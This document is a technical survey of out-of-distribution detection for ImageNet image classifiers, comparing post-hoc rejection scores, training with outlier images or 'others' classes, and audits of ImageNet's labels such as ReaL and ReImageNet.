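To see how much of this happens on ImageNet-1k, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate known from unknown images by their features. It was trained on examples of both, an advantage that no real detector has. It still made mistakes on hard unknown classes, and even with a very large DINOv2 network its error (100% minus its AUROC) was over 5%. They treat this error as irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That goes a little too far, because a more flexible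 classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed.

A detector may fail to use the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images even when the features contain it. Li and colleagues reduced the features to fewer directions, using the unknown images to choose how many. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance which unknown images the detector would face.

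For the scores based on logits, they looked for both kinds of mistake:

- Familiar but uncertain: they took ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label, like the strawberry and the apple. When the task was to tell these photographs from unknown classes, AUROC was only around 60%.
- Unfamiliar but certain: on photographs of striped textures, which are not among the thousand classes, the scores did no better than chance.

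Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, the average FPR@95 for confidence, maximum logit, energy and a fourth score, entropy, was over 60%, meaning that most of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar at the usual threshold.

Adding confidence to the Mahalanobis score improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other test sets.

Li and colleagues also tested detecting unfamiliar images by measuring uncertainty about a network's weights, for instance by comparing the predictions of many plausible versions of its last layer. With more training photographs of the known classes, their predictions become more similar, even on images outside those classes. In their experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

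Estimating p(x), the probability of the picture among known images, has a related flaw. By Bayes' rule,

probability that x is unknown ∝ p(x | unknown) / p(x)

The score measures only the denominator, p(x), which is how common a picture is among known images. Two pictures that are equally rare among known images get the same score, even if one is more common among unknown images and so more likely to be unknown. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem with features from a ResNet-50. They gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis model with one that treats all directions alike. With each step, the model described the known images less well but detected unknown images better.

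The argument proves that these scores must make some mistakes, and the experiments show that the mistakes are common. A check based on an imperfect score can still be useful, as Bendale and Boult's test had already shown by correcting thousands of errors. With an FPR@95 of 60%, a check removes 400 of every 1,000 unknown images and loses 50 of every 1,000 known ones. If a confident label on an unknown image does as much harm as losing a known one, then by a rough calculation the check does more good than harm once more than about one image in nine is unknown. The real proportion needed is probably lower, because a network tends to mislabel many of the low-scoring known images anyway.

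This reply is strongest for someone who wants fewer wrong labels and can send the rejected images to a person. A photograph with both a strawberry and an apple is arguably worth sending. The reply is much weaker for someone who needs a guarantee, since the elephant seals that look most like sea lions are not rejected. Li and colleagues also accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because the network learns more features that may be relevant. That may explain Vaze's correlation better than calibration does.

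### Comparisons across networks

Recent studies have compared the scores on several networks, and their ranking changes from one network to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) used a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet-1k. The figures are averages over eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from animals similar to the known classes to handwritten digits.

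| Score | ViT AUROC | ViT FPR@95 | ResNet AUROC | ResNet FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.8% | 90.5% | 87.1% | 40.0% |
| Maximum logit | 75.3% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 40.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.4% | 35.2% | 74.0% | 57.8% |
| ViM | 89.3% | 36.0% | 89.3% | 29.3% |
| SAID | 92.4% | 26.4% | 89.6% | 30.5% |

Energy is 13 points better than Mahalanobis on the ResNet but almost 19 points worse on the Vision Transformer. Someone who chose energy for its results on ResNets and then switched to the Vision Transformer would end up accepting nine in ten unknown images. The comparison doesn't include *Mahalanobis++*, which might have narrowed the gap on the ResNet.

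ViM and SAID did well on both networks. ViM lowers the energy score when part of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which known images usually vary. SAID uses a second network to convert the features at several layers into a small number of active concepts, then compares these with the average for the predicted class. Karmacharya and colleagues designed SAID, so its lead needs independent confirmation. On the ResNet, ViM was 7 points behind the maximum logit for the unknown classes most similar to ImageNet-1k, a weakness that its average doesn't show.

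The energy score's trouble with newer networks is not confined to one design. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares methods that edit the features before they compute a score from the logits. Its AUROC figures for networks trained on ImageNet-1k use a different selection of unknown images:

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
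| Energy, features unedited | 84.0% | 76.8% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 56.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

ConvNeXt-B labels known images more accurately than ResNet-50, but the energy score is close to chance at spotting unfamiliar images when used with ConvNeXt-B. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets is therefore a poor guide for choosing between different designs, at least with this score.

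SCALE and ASH-S fail on ConvNeXt and Vision Transformers because these networks have negative features as well as positive ones. SCALE multiplies all the features by e^r, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. ASH-S multiplies only the largest features by e^r and sets the others to zero. In a ResNet, the ReLU before the last layer makes every feature zero or positive, so r is never less than 1. For example, if the features are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the top half count as the largest, r is 10/7, or 1.43. With features of 4, 3, −2 and −4, r is only 1/7, and slightly different numbers would make it negative, so the multiplier no longer measures what its designers intended. An AUROC of 22.7% means that the method usually ranks unknown images as more familiar than known ones.

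RAS, the paper's own proposal, makes no assumption about signs. It sorts an image's features by size and replaces the largest with the average largest value among known images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on, so that only each feature's rank is kept. RAS scores nearly 4 points lower than SCALE on the ResNet but well above it on the other three networks.

No score in these studies is best on every network. Krumpl and colleagues found the same for 21 detectors on their 56 ResNet-50s, even though those networks all had the same design. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best score also depends on the purpose of the check. Simple scores based on the probabilities were best at catching wrong labels on known images, for both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, but the best scores for unknown images depended on the network and on how different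 the images were from the known ones.

They also tried to predict which scores will suit a network before any unknown images are available for testing. Their program takes eight measurements of the trained network, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster around their average, and returns a shortlist of scores. They fitted it on networks of one design, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by using the strongest single score everywhere. Someone must still choose from the shortlist, and the networks in that test were trained on datasets with at most 200 classes.

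## Training classifiers to answer "none of these", 2018–2026

A post-hoc score can only use the features a network already has, and ordinary training includes no images from outside the network's list of labels. The direct remedy is to change the training. Most versions of this remedy need outsiders, which are images of unknown classes collected for training.

### An extra class

The oldest version adds one more term to softmax. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace it to a character recogniser that Ofer Matan and colleagues built in 1990, where the new term came from a constant α:

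probability of class c = e^(z_c) / (e^α + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

If an image's logits are all well below α, the extra term takes most of the probability, leaving little for any class. In ordinary softmax, the class probabilities sum to 1 however low the logits are.

A background class replaces the constant with a logit that the network computes for each image. In training, an image that belongs to none of the K known classes has a target of 1 for the background class and 0 for the others. R-CNN's "background" class works this way, as did the 1,001st class that Nguyen and colleagues filled with fooling images.

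Dhamija and colleagues object that training with a background class assumes the unknown examples used in training represent those that will appear later. This holds almost by construction for datasets such as PASCAL VOC, but not for the world at large. They also object that the network must gather all unknown examples in one region of its feature space, whatever they look like. In a digit classifier, for example, the letter O resembles a zero and the letter l resembles a one, yet training must move both letters to the same region.

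A classifier with a background class can still mistake unfamiliar images for the classes it knows. In one experiment, a digit classifier used only two features, so that each image could be plotted as a point. Its background class was trained on Latin letters, and it was then tested on characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Most of the characters landed in the background region, but many overlapped with the digits, and some of those got a high probability for a digit.

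### Equal probabilities and small features

Dhamija and colleagues propose to keep the K classes and give outsiders a target of 1/K for each one. They call the result the entropic open-set loss. Known images keep the ordinary loss, and for an outsider it is

loss = −(1/K) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_K)

where p_c is the probability of class c. Take the three-class example again, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the picture is an outsider, its loss is 1.41. The lowest possible value is ln 3, or 1.10, when each class has a third.

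The slope for each logit is its probability minus 1/K, which here gives +0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. Training therefore lowers the largest logit and raises the other two. If the outsiders include a photograph of an elephant seal, training lowers its high "sea lion" logit. Ordinary training lowers the "sea lion" logit only for photographs of other listed classes, such as violins.

This loss also tends to shrink the features. If the last layer has no bias terms, an image whose features are all zero has logits of zero, and so equal probabilities. Dhamija and colleagues prove that zero features minimise the loss for an outsider. Large features can also minimise it if they cancel out in the logits, but a small change to the image could then make the probabilities unequal. A second version, the Objectosphere loss, therefore penalises long feature vectors for outsiders and vectors shorter than a chosen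 minimum for known images. This widens a difference in vector length that ordinary networks already show.

A network trained this way still returns one of its K labels for every image. It needs a confidence threshold to answer "none of these", but its confidence on images outside the K classes should now be low enough for a threshold to work.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed a very similar method under the name outlier exposure, which Roady and colleagues describe as training a classifier to spread its probability evenly over background images. The total has the form

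loss = average loss on known images + λ × average equal-probability loss on outsiders

where λ sets how much the outsiders count. Other variants push outsiders towards a low energy score instead.

### A separate question for each class

PASCAL VOC asked about each class separately, and a network can do the same if its builders replace softmax with one sigmoid per class:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

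Softmax turns logits of −8, −9 and −10 into a top confidence of 0.67, but applying a sigmoid to each logit gives values no higher than about 0.0003. A check on the sigmoid values can therefore reject an image when every class gets a low value.

The training target is "yes" for the labelled class and "no" for all the others, so training doesn't require images from outside the known classes. Each class gets far more "no" images than "yes" images, so Roady and colleagues reweighted the loss to balance them. They trained 18-layer ResNets on 500 of the ImageNet-1k classes with three methods. The equal-probability method also included a penalty on feature length, and its outside images came from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. The table gives the AUROC with the largest output as the score.

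| Training | Random noise | Places photographs | The other 500 ImageNet-1k classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 97.6% | 82.3% | 78.5% |
| Sigmoids | 99.8% | 73.7% | 69.8% |
| Equal probabilities for outsiders | 90.5% | 91.0% | 79.5% |

Sigmoids were almost 9 points worse than softmax at rejecting unfamiliar images on both sets of photographs. Roady and colleagues point out that sigmoids can make the known classes more compact without affecting where an unknown image lands among the features. Every "no" example used in training is still a picture of something on the list. ImageNet's missing labels may also make rejection worse, since an apple in a photograph labelled "strawberry" counts as a "no" for apples. However, when the team trained on 217 Places classes instead of ImageNet, sigmoids did 3 to 5 points better than softmax on photographs.

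Training on outsiders gave a gain of 8.7 points when the test images came from Places, which also supplied the training outsiders, and 1 point when they came from unused ImageNet classes. ODIN, a stronger post-hoc score, gave gains of 5.1 and 0.4 points. On random noise, which should be the easiest case, the confidence check got worse.

### Groups with their own "others"

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained a "none of these" answer without using images from outside the label list. They first found that the confidence check's FPR@95 rose from 17% with 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes to 77% with all 1,000. They reasoned that it should be easier to tell whether an image belongs to a broad group, such as animals, than to decide about a thousand narrow classes.

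1. Divide the classes into groups. For ImageNet-1k, Huang and Li used eight broad WordNet categories, including animals, artifacts, plants and fungi.
2. Add an "others" answer to each group, and apply softmax within each group separately.
3. For each training photograph, set the target to the labelled class in its own group and to "others" in every other group. The loss is the sum of the groups' cross-entropy losses.
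4. For a new image, find the smallest "others" probability in any group. The score is this number with a minus sign.

A photograph of a violin serves as an "others" example for the animal group, so training needs no extra images. An image that belongs to no group should get a high "others" probability in every group, whereas an image of a known class should get a low one in its own group.

Suppose there are only two groups, animals (sea lion and Samoyed) and objects (violin and teapot). With invented logits:

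| Image | Sea lion, Samoyed, others | Violin, teapot, others | The two "others" probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 5, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 5 | 0.01 and 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Mushroom | 0, 1, 4 | 1, 0, 3 | 0.94 and 0.84 | −0.84 |
| Elephant seal | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 5 | 0.05 and 0.98 | −0.05 |

For the sea lion, "others" in the animal group gets a probability of e^0 / (e^5 + e^1 + e^0), or about 0.007. A threshold of −0.5 accepts the sea lion and rejects the mushroom, but it also accepts the elephant seal. The animal group learned "others" from violins and teapots, not from animals missing from the list, so nothing in the training discourages it from labeling such an animal a sea lion.

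Huang and Li retrained only the last layer of a 101-layer ResNet and tested it on four sets of unfamiliar images, which showed plants, outdoor scenes and textures. The average FPR@95 was:

| Method | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 77.0% |
| Energy | 71.0% |
| KL matching | 54.3% |
| MOS | 40.0% |

KL matching compares an image's list of probabilities with a typical list for each class. With MOS, accuracy on known images hardly changed, at 75.16% compared with 75.20% for ordinary softmax. MOS did best on plants, mistaking only 9.3% of the images for known classes, and worst on textures, at 60.4%, where KL matching did better. None of the four test sets consisted of unlisted animals, so the results don't show how MOS would handle the elephant seal.

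Some of MOS's benefit apparently comes from having an "others" answer at all, not just from grouping classes sensibly. When Huang and Li assigned classes to eight groups at random, MOS still beat the confidence check on three of the four sets, although accuracy fell by about a point.

### Seen and new kinds of outsider

The Places result above suggests that a network learns to reject little besides the outsiders it trained on. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther designed three tests to check this in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2023). Each divides part of the ImageNet-1k list into known classes, outsider classes that the network trains to reject, and new classes that appear only in the test.

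| Test | Known classes | Outsiders in training | New classes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 things that aren't animals |
| Medium | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| Hard | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same broad categories | 164 from the same broad categories |

"Easy" and "hard" refer to rejection. Labelling the known classes is actually harder in the easy test, because they are all dogs.

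AUROC and FPR@95 don't measure whether an accepted image gets the right label, so Palechor and colleagues used a metric from Dhamija's work that does. They set the threshold so that a given share of unknown images passed, then counted the known images that passed and got the correct label.

They trained 50-layer ResNets with ordinary softmax, with a background class and with the equal-probability loss. In 2024, Bisgin and colleagues, a team that included Palechor and Günther, ran a larger comparison on the same tests. These are their figures for the confidence check when 10% of the unknown images pass:

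| Test | Images to reject | Ordinary softmax | Background class | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Seen kinds | 44.1% | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| Easy | New kinds | 55.0% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Medium | Seen kinds | 33.9% | 46.8% | 60.6% |
| Medium | New kinds | 44.0% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| Hard | Seen kinds | 43.3% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Hard | New kinds | 54.0% | 54.9% | 56.8% |

"Seen kinds" are new photographs of the outsider classes used in training. The equal-probability loss scored 22 to 27 points higher than ordinary softmax on seen kinds. On new kinds, it scored 12 points higher in the easy test, but only 4 points higher in the medium test and 3 in the hard one. The background class gained 12 to 18 points on seen kinds and almost nothing on new kinds, and in the medium test it scored 4 points lower than training without outsiders.

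In all three tests, the ordinary network rejected the new kinds more easily than the seen kinds, and both forms of outsider training reversed that order. The drop on new kinds therefore isn't due to harder images.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the background class, which held all the outsiders, because the teams weighted the loss so that each class counted equally. In the easy test, this made one outsider count about a seventieth as much as one known photograph, whereas the equal-probability loss counted them the same. Palechor and colleagues concede that their weighting may have been too drastic. In the hard test, however, the equal-probability loss reduced accuracy on known images from 77.7% to 76.3% when no images were rejected.

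### Whether nearby outsiders are enough

Classifiers trained to answer "none of these" are likely to have trouble with new kinds of unfamiliar images. Dhamija and colleagues note that the known classes are finite and the unknown ones infinite, so any set of unfamiliar training images covers only a small part of what might turn up. Even a modest set is hard to assemble for ImageNet-1k, and Roady and colleagues, like Huang and Li, consider the task nearly impractical at that scale.

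One could reply that outsiders don't need to cover everything, because a network trained to recognise only dogs and reject wolves and foxes should easily reject a lorry too. Palechor and colleagues chose their outsiders on this principle, citing an earlier finding by Dhamija's team that outsiders far from the known classes don't help.

The easy test supports the reply. After training with four-legged animals as outsiders, the network accepted and correctly labelled 66.7% of the dogs while also accepting a tenth of the non-animals. That is close to its 68.4% accuracy with no check. But Bisgin and colleagues got 65.6% by using the maximum logit on the ordinary network, which was trained without outsiders.

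The hard test gave more discouraging results. Its outsiders came from the same broad categories as the known classes, so they were about as similar to those classes as possible, yet training on them added less than 3 points when the network had to reject other unfamiliar classes from those categories. Training on images of wolves may help a network reject lorries without necessarily helping it reject foxes. With a thousand known classes, each with its own close relatives, even covering just those relatives would take an enormous collection of images.

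Another option is to manufacture the outsiders. PROSER, one of the methods in the 2024 comparison, takes the mid-level features a and b of two training images from different classes and blends them into a new set:

outsider = β × a + (1 − β) × b

It then trains extra "unknown" outputs on the blends. Starting from the ordinary network, it beat the confidence check by about 3 points against new kinds in both the easy and medium tests, but did 2 points worse in the hard test. Features halfway between two known classes evidently aren't very good substitutes for real classes that resemble them.

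Equal-probability training can also improve the results of post-hoc scores. In the easy test, with a stricter threshold that let through only 1% of new kinds, the confidence check scored 31.9% on the ordinary network and 40.8% on the retrained one. OpenMax scored 55.4% and 58.6% respectively, so the choice of score mattered more than retraining with outsiders. In the hard test, no combination of training and score was clearly best against new kinds, and Bisgin and colleagues found no reasonable improvement over a simple confidence threshold when known and unknown classes are similar.

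### Accuracy recipes and rejection

Most people download a network that somebody else trained for accuracy alone. How it was trained still affects how well it rejects unfamiliar images, because training shapes the logits and features that every post-hoc score relies on.

Label smoothing moves a small share ε of the target from the labelled class to all K classes equally. With ε = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the labelled class has a target of 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. The loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, whereas with ordinary targets a bigger lead always lowers the loss. Mixup also limits the lead, as does CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another and divides the target between their labels by area. These limits leave familiar images less room to stand out from unfamiliar ones by their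 high logits.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured the effect of such choices on the 56 ResNet-50s mentioned earlier. Among networks less accurate than the one trained with the original recipe (76.19%), accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.38, mostly because of networks trained on images altered to mislead them, which lowers accuracy. Among networks at or above that level, the correlation was only −0.08, which suggests that extra accuracy stops helping but does little harm.

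The scores varied widely around that average, though. SCALE and ReAct, a method that caps unusually large features, did much worse with the more accurate recipes. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, fell by an average of only 1.7 points from its result with the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and a newer PyTorch recipe compress the features and narrow the range of the maximum logit, so that known and unknown images overlap more. Their analysis doesn't separate label smoothing from the other ingredients. They suspect that researchers developed many scores on networks trained with the original recipe, in effect tuning them to its quirks. The particular pairing of recipe and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone.

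Krumpl and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation for the link between accuracy and rejection. Confidence separates unknown images from known ones well when the network labels the known images correctly, with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but the AUROC is only 67.7% when the network mislabels them. A more accurate network mislabels fewer known images, so it has fewer to confuse with unknown ones. Yet AUROC still rose and then fell as accuracy increased when they included only correctly labelled known images, so mislabelling can't fully explain the link.

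This complicates the advice from Vaze and colleagues to train a better classifier, since they started from poorly trained networks and tested few scores. Huang and Li saw a similar conflict on a smaller scale. Retraining more layers of their network made it more accurate but sometimes worse at rejecting unfamiliar images, perhaps because the features became too closely fitted to the labels.

Fitting the training data closely can also help a classifier reject unfamiliar images. Late in training, the features of each class tend to shrink towards their average, which researchers call neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments in which Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training. More collapse made unfamiliar images easier to detect but made the network generalise less well to unfamiliar data.

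## What relabelling found, and which cues networks learned, 2018–2026

The methods described so far assume that ImageNet-1k's labels are correct, in both training and scoring. ImageNet's own checks had put label accuracy at about 99.7%, but they compared each picture with only one proposed label. From 2020, several teams asked people to compare multiple labels for the same picture, and the original labels looked much less reliable.

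### The first audits

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and first had workers judge possible labels one at a time, as ImageNet's own workers had done. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers approved some other label at least as often as the official one. Workers sometimes approved as many as ten labels for what they saw as a single object. When other workers had to choose between the most plausible labels, they picked far fewer labels.

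Approval of a single label is therefore weak evidence that the label is the best one on the list. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who knows little about dogs might accept most of those labels for a photo of any terrier. If the image search returned the wrong breed, the vote was unlikely to correct the error.

The second group also marked every listed object they could see. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained more than one. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one ImageNet had labelled.

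*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) relabelled the whole validation set. Six trained networks proposed labels, about seven per image. For roughly half of the images, every network agreed with the official label, so the team kept it. For the other 24,889, five people judged up to eight labels side by side. The resulting set, known as ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the remaining 3,163 images have none.

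Under ReaL, an answer is correct if it matches any of an image's labels. ImageNet's own labels score 90.02%, and the two best single networks of the time scored 90.54% and 90.55%. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels therefore agreed with people slightly more often than the labels did. The comparison favours the networks a little, because networks also proposed the candidate labels. Even so, it suggests that a network could no longer improve much by matching the official labels more closely. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 extra points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

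Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for outright mistakes. A program used a trained network's predictions to flag 5,440 validation images as possibly mislabelled. Five workers then reviewed each image and chose the official label, the program's alternative, both or neither. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three of the five chose the official label. Most workers chose the alternative for 1,428 of these, both labels for 597 and neither for 293, and there was no majority for the other 598. The true number of errors is probably higher, because nobody checked the unflagged images.

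The audits also disagree with each other. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) found that at least two audits had covered 57.2% of the validation images, but they agreed completely on only 33% of the full set. Each team had interpreted the classes in its own way, and many of the classes are open to interpretation.

### Classes that overlap

ImageNet's organisers had made sure that no class was an ancestor of another in WordNet. Kisel and colleagues nevertheless found 151 problematic classes, which they sorted into 48 groups. The classes in a group can be related in several ways:

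- One class includes another. Indian and African elephants are also "tuskers", and a bathtub is also a "tub".
- One class is part of another. Most computer keyboards have a "space bar", and nearly every "sports car" has a "car wheel".
- Two classes mean the same thing to most people, such as "laptop" and "notebook".
- Two classes usually appear together, such as "sea anemone" and "anemone fish".

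Some of these overlaps arose only when the team collected the pictures. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses, which also have their own class.

The "tiger cat" class is an even stranger mixture. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, which many people would call a tabby, but "tabby" is a separate class. Some of the photographs show South American wild cats also called tiger cats, and others show tigers, which have their own class. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open model that uses words as labels, on the training photographs of tiger cats. It labelled 57.2% of them "tabby", 23.8% "tiger" and only 6.9% "tiger cat". A model's labels are less reliable than checked ones, but the share of tigers is probably about right, because OpenCLIP correctly labelled 99.2% of the photographs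 in the tiger class.

Wild animals are a particular problem, because telling species apart takes knowledge that most workers lacked. They account for 269 of the thousand classes. Luccioni and Rolnick, who examined these classes with ecologists in *Bugs in the Data* (2022), judged that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with other classes. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel the validation images of four classes from the weasel family:

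| Class | Images with a correct label |
|---|---|
| Mink | 68% |
| Weasel | 44% |
| Polecat | 32% |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% |

The 2% is one photograph out of 50. Another 80% of the photographs labelled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, which have no class in ImageNet-1k. The full name of the class includes the word "ferret", which may explain why they were included. Strictly, most photographs in this class are unknown-class images, yet a network that labels a pet ferret "black-footed ferret" is scored as correct.

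Synonymous classes also affect checks for unfamiliar images. A classifier may split the probability between "laptop" and "notebook", as it does between similar dog breeds, so a confidence check may reject a clear photograph of a laptop as unfamiliar.

Kisel and colleagues found that 797 images in ImageNet's validation set have an exact copy in the training set with a different label. A network that had memorised the training set perfectly would get all 797 wrong. Excluding these images raises the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, from 85.6% to 86.5%.

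### ReImageNet

In 2026 the same group in Prague published a new set of labels, ReImageNet, for all 50,000 validation images. Earlier audits had accepted the original class definitions, but Volkov and colleagues revised those too. They trained seven annotators, none of them specialists in the subjects of the classes, and worked as follows:

1. They divided the thousand classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven, so that an annotator had to keep only a few in mind at once.
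2. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images and wrote a working definition of each class in a shared table. If the name didn't fit the pictures, the team changed the name. WordNet's "ear" or "spike" refers to grain, for example, but nearly all the photographs show corn on the cob.
3. For each image, one program suggested boxes around objects and another listed 20 likely labels, with example pictures. The annotator could accept, change or ignore the suggestions.
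4. The annotator drew a box around each listed object and gave it one or more labels, or recorded that the image showed nothing from the list.
5. In a second round, which was still under way when the paper appeared, annotators returned to the images with the finished guidelines and suggestions from newer models.

The team had expected to write the guidelines once, but had to keep changing them because of annotators' questions. At first, annotators labelled every object they could find. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard someone looked. The team then limited the task to objects that a person notices on first seeing the picture.

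| Valid labels in the image | Images | Official label among them | Official label not among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31,448 | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 16,666 | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | 1,886 | 0 | 1,886 |

The last column adds up to 6,036 images, so about 12% of the official labels are wrong. This includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the list. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of the images, compared with 14.9% in ReaL and 21.6% in the sample that Tsipras and colleagues checked. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their original rule of labelling everything. Their count also includes single objects with more than one label, such as a wool cardigan, because "cardigan" and "wool" are both classes. There is probably no single correct figure, since the count depends on which objects someone considers worth naming.

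The 1,886 images with no valid label can make a good detector look worse than it is on the measures used earlier. A test that uses the whole validation set as its in-distribution images counts them as familiar. To compute FPR@95, the detector must accept 95% of the set, so it can reject only 2,500 images. If it correctly rejects all 1,886, it has 614 rejections left for ordinary photographs that happen to score low. It may then need a lower threshold to stay within the limit, which lets in more unfamiliar images.

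The 12% applies only to the validation images, and the training images can differ from them even within a class. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires. The best evidence about the training labels comes from Beyer and colleagues, who split the training set into ten parts and labelled each part with a network trained on the other nine. The network's labels differed from about 10% of the official labels, though some of the differences must be the network's mistakes.

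ReImageNet will also contain errors. Its annotators all come from Europe and had to look up unfamiliar clothing and wildlife online, and the suggested labels may have influenced them. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version that covered 625 classes. They chose images for which the answer from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, differed from the new labels, and showed annotators the competing answers without naming their sources. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

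### How a label rewards a cue

Wrong and missing labels distort a network's measured accuracy and also affect what it learns. Suppose many photographs show both a monitor and a desktop computer, and half are labelled "monitor" and half "desktop computer", depending on which search found them. Even a network that recognises both objects perfectly can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69.

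Suppose that four out of five photographs with a keyboard in view have the label "desktop computer", and four out of five without one have the label "monitor". A network that uses the keyboard can give the more likely label a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, which cuts the average loss to 0.50. Training therefore teaches it to use the keyboard, even though the computer and the monitor are both present either way. Any other feature that helps predict the label can lower the loss in the same way, including the background, the camera angle and the style of a product photograph.

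Beyer and colleagues looked for signs of this in real networks. They calculated how often a network would match ImageNet's label if it knew all the valid labels for each image and picked one at random. For an image with three valid labels, it would match one time in three. If chance alone decided which valid label an image got, no network could do better.

| Class | Random valid label | VGG-16, an older network | Noisy Student, one of the best in 2020 |
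|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100.0% |

Of the images with a desktop computer, 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, yet the network Noisy Student predicted the official label 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues found that the best networks predicted the official label better than random choice would across the 253 ambiguous classes they examined. They concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from learning the quirks of its labels.

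Tsipras and colleagues also checked whether networks beat random choice simply by naming the most prominent object. In images where people had chosen a different main object from the labelled one, networks still matched the label far more often than a random choice between the objects would. For instance, people looking at a soldier in a pickelhaube, a German spiked helmet, tended to answer "military uniform", while networks answered "pickelhaube". Most photographs of pickelhaubes also show a uniform, but few photographs of uniforms show a pickelhaube, so when both are present the label is more likely to be "pickelhaube". The helmet is there, so the answer isn't wrong, but it reflects how ImageNet's team found its pictures.

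Some pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", offer no such cue. Tsipras and colleagues found that no network did much better than chance at telling the two classes in such pairs apart. This is probably because the image searches for both classes returned the same kinds of picture.

Networks can also learn to repeat systematic labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on images whose wrong labels people could correct, larger networks matched the original label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. These errors are too few to change the ranking of networks on ImageNet. But if the share of such images were 6 percentage points higher, an 18-layer ResNet would beat a 50-layer one on the corrected labels.

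The results on ReImageNet fit this pattern. EVA-02, one of the most accurate networks trained on ImageNet-1k, correctly classifies 96.9% of single-label images whose official label is right, but only 35.6% of those whose official label is wrong. Many of the mislabelled images are difficult, but difficulty alone would not explain why GPT-5.4, which depends much less on ImageNet's labels, does worse than EVA-02 on the first group (80.9%) and better on the second (46.1%).

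A training experiment by Beyer and colleagues suggests that better labels would help. They removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels did not match their network's predictions, and replaced softmax with a sigmoid for each class so that two labels could both get high values.

| Training of a 50-layer ResNet | ImageNet accuracy | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 90 passes through the data | 76.0% | 82.5% |
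| Ordinary, 900 passes | 75.9% | 81.6% |
| Cleaned labels and sigmoids, 900 passes | 78.5% | 84.1% |

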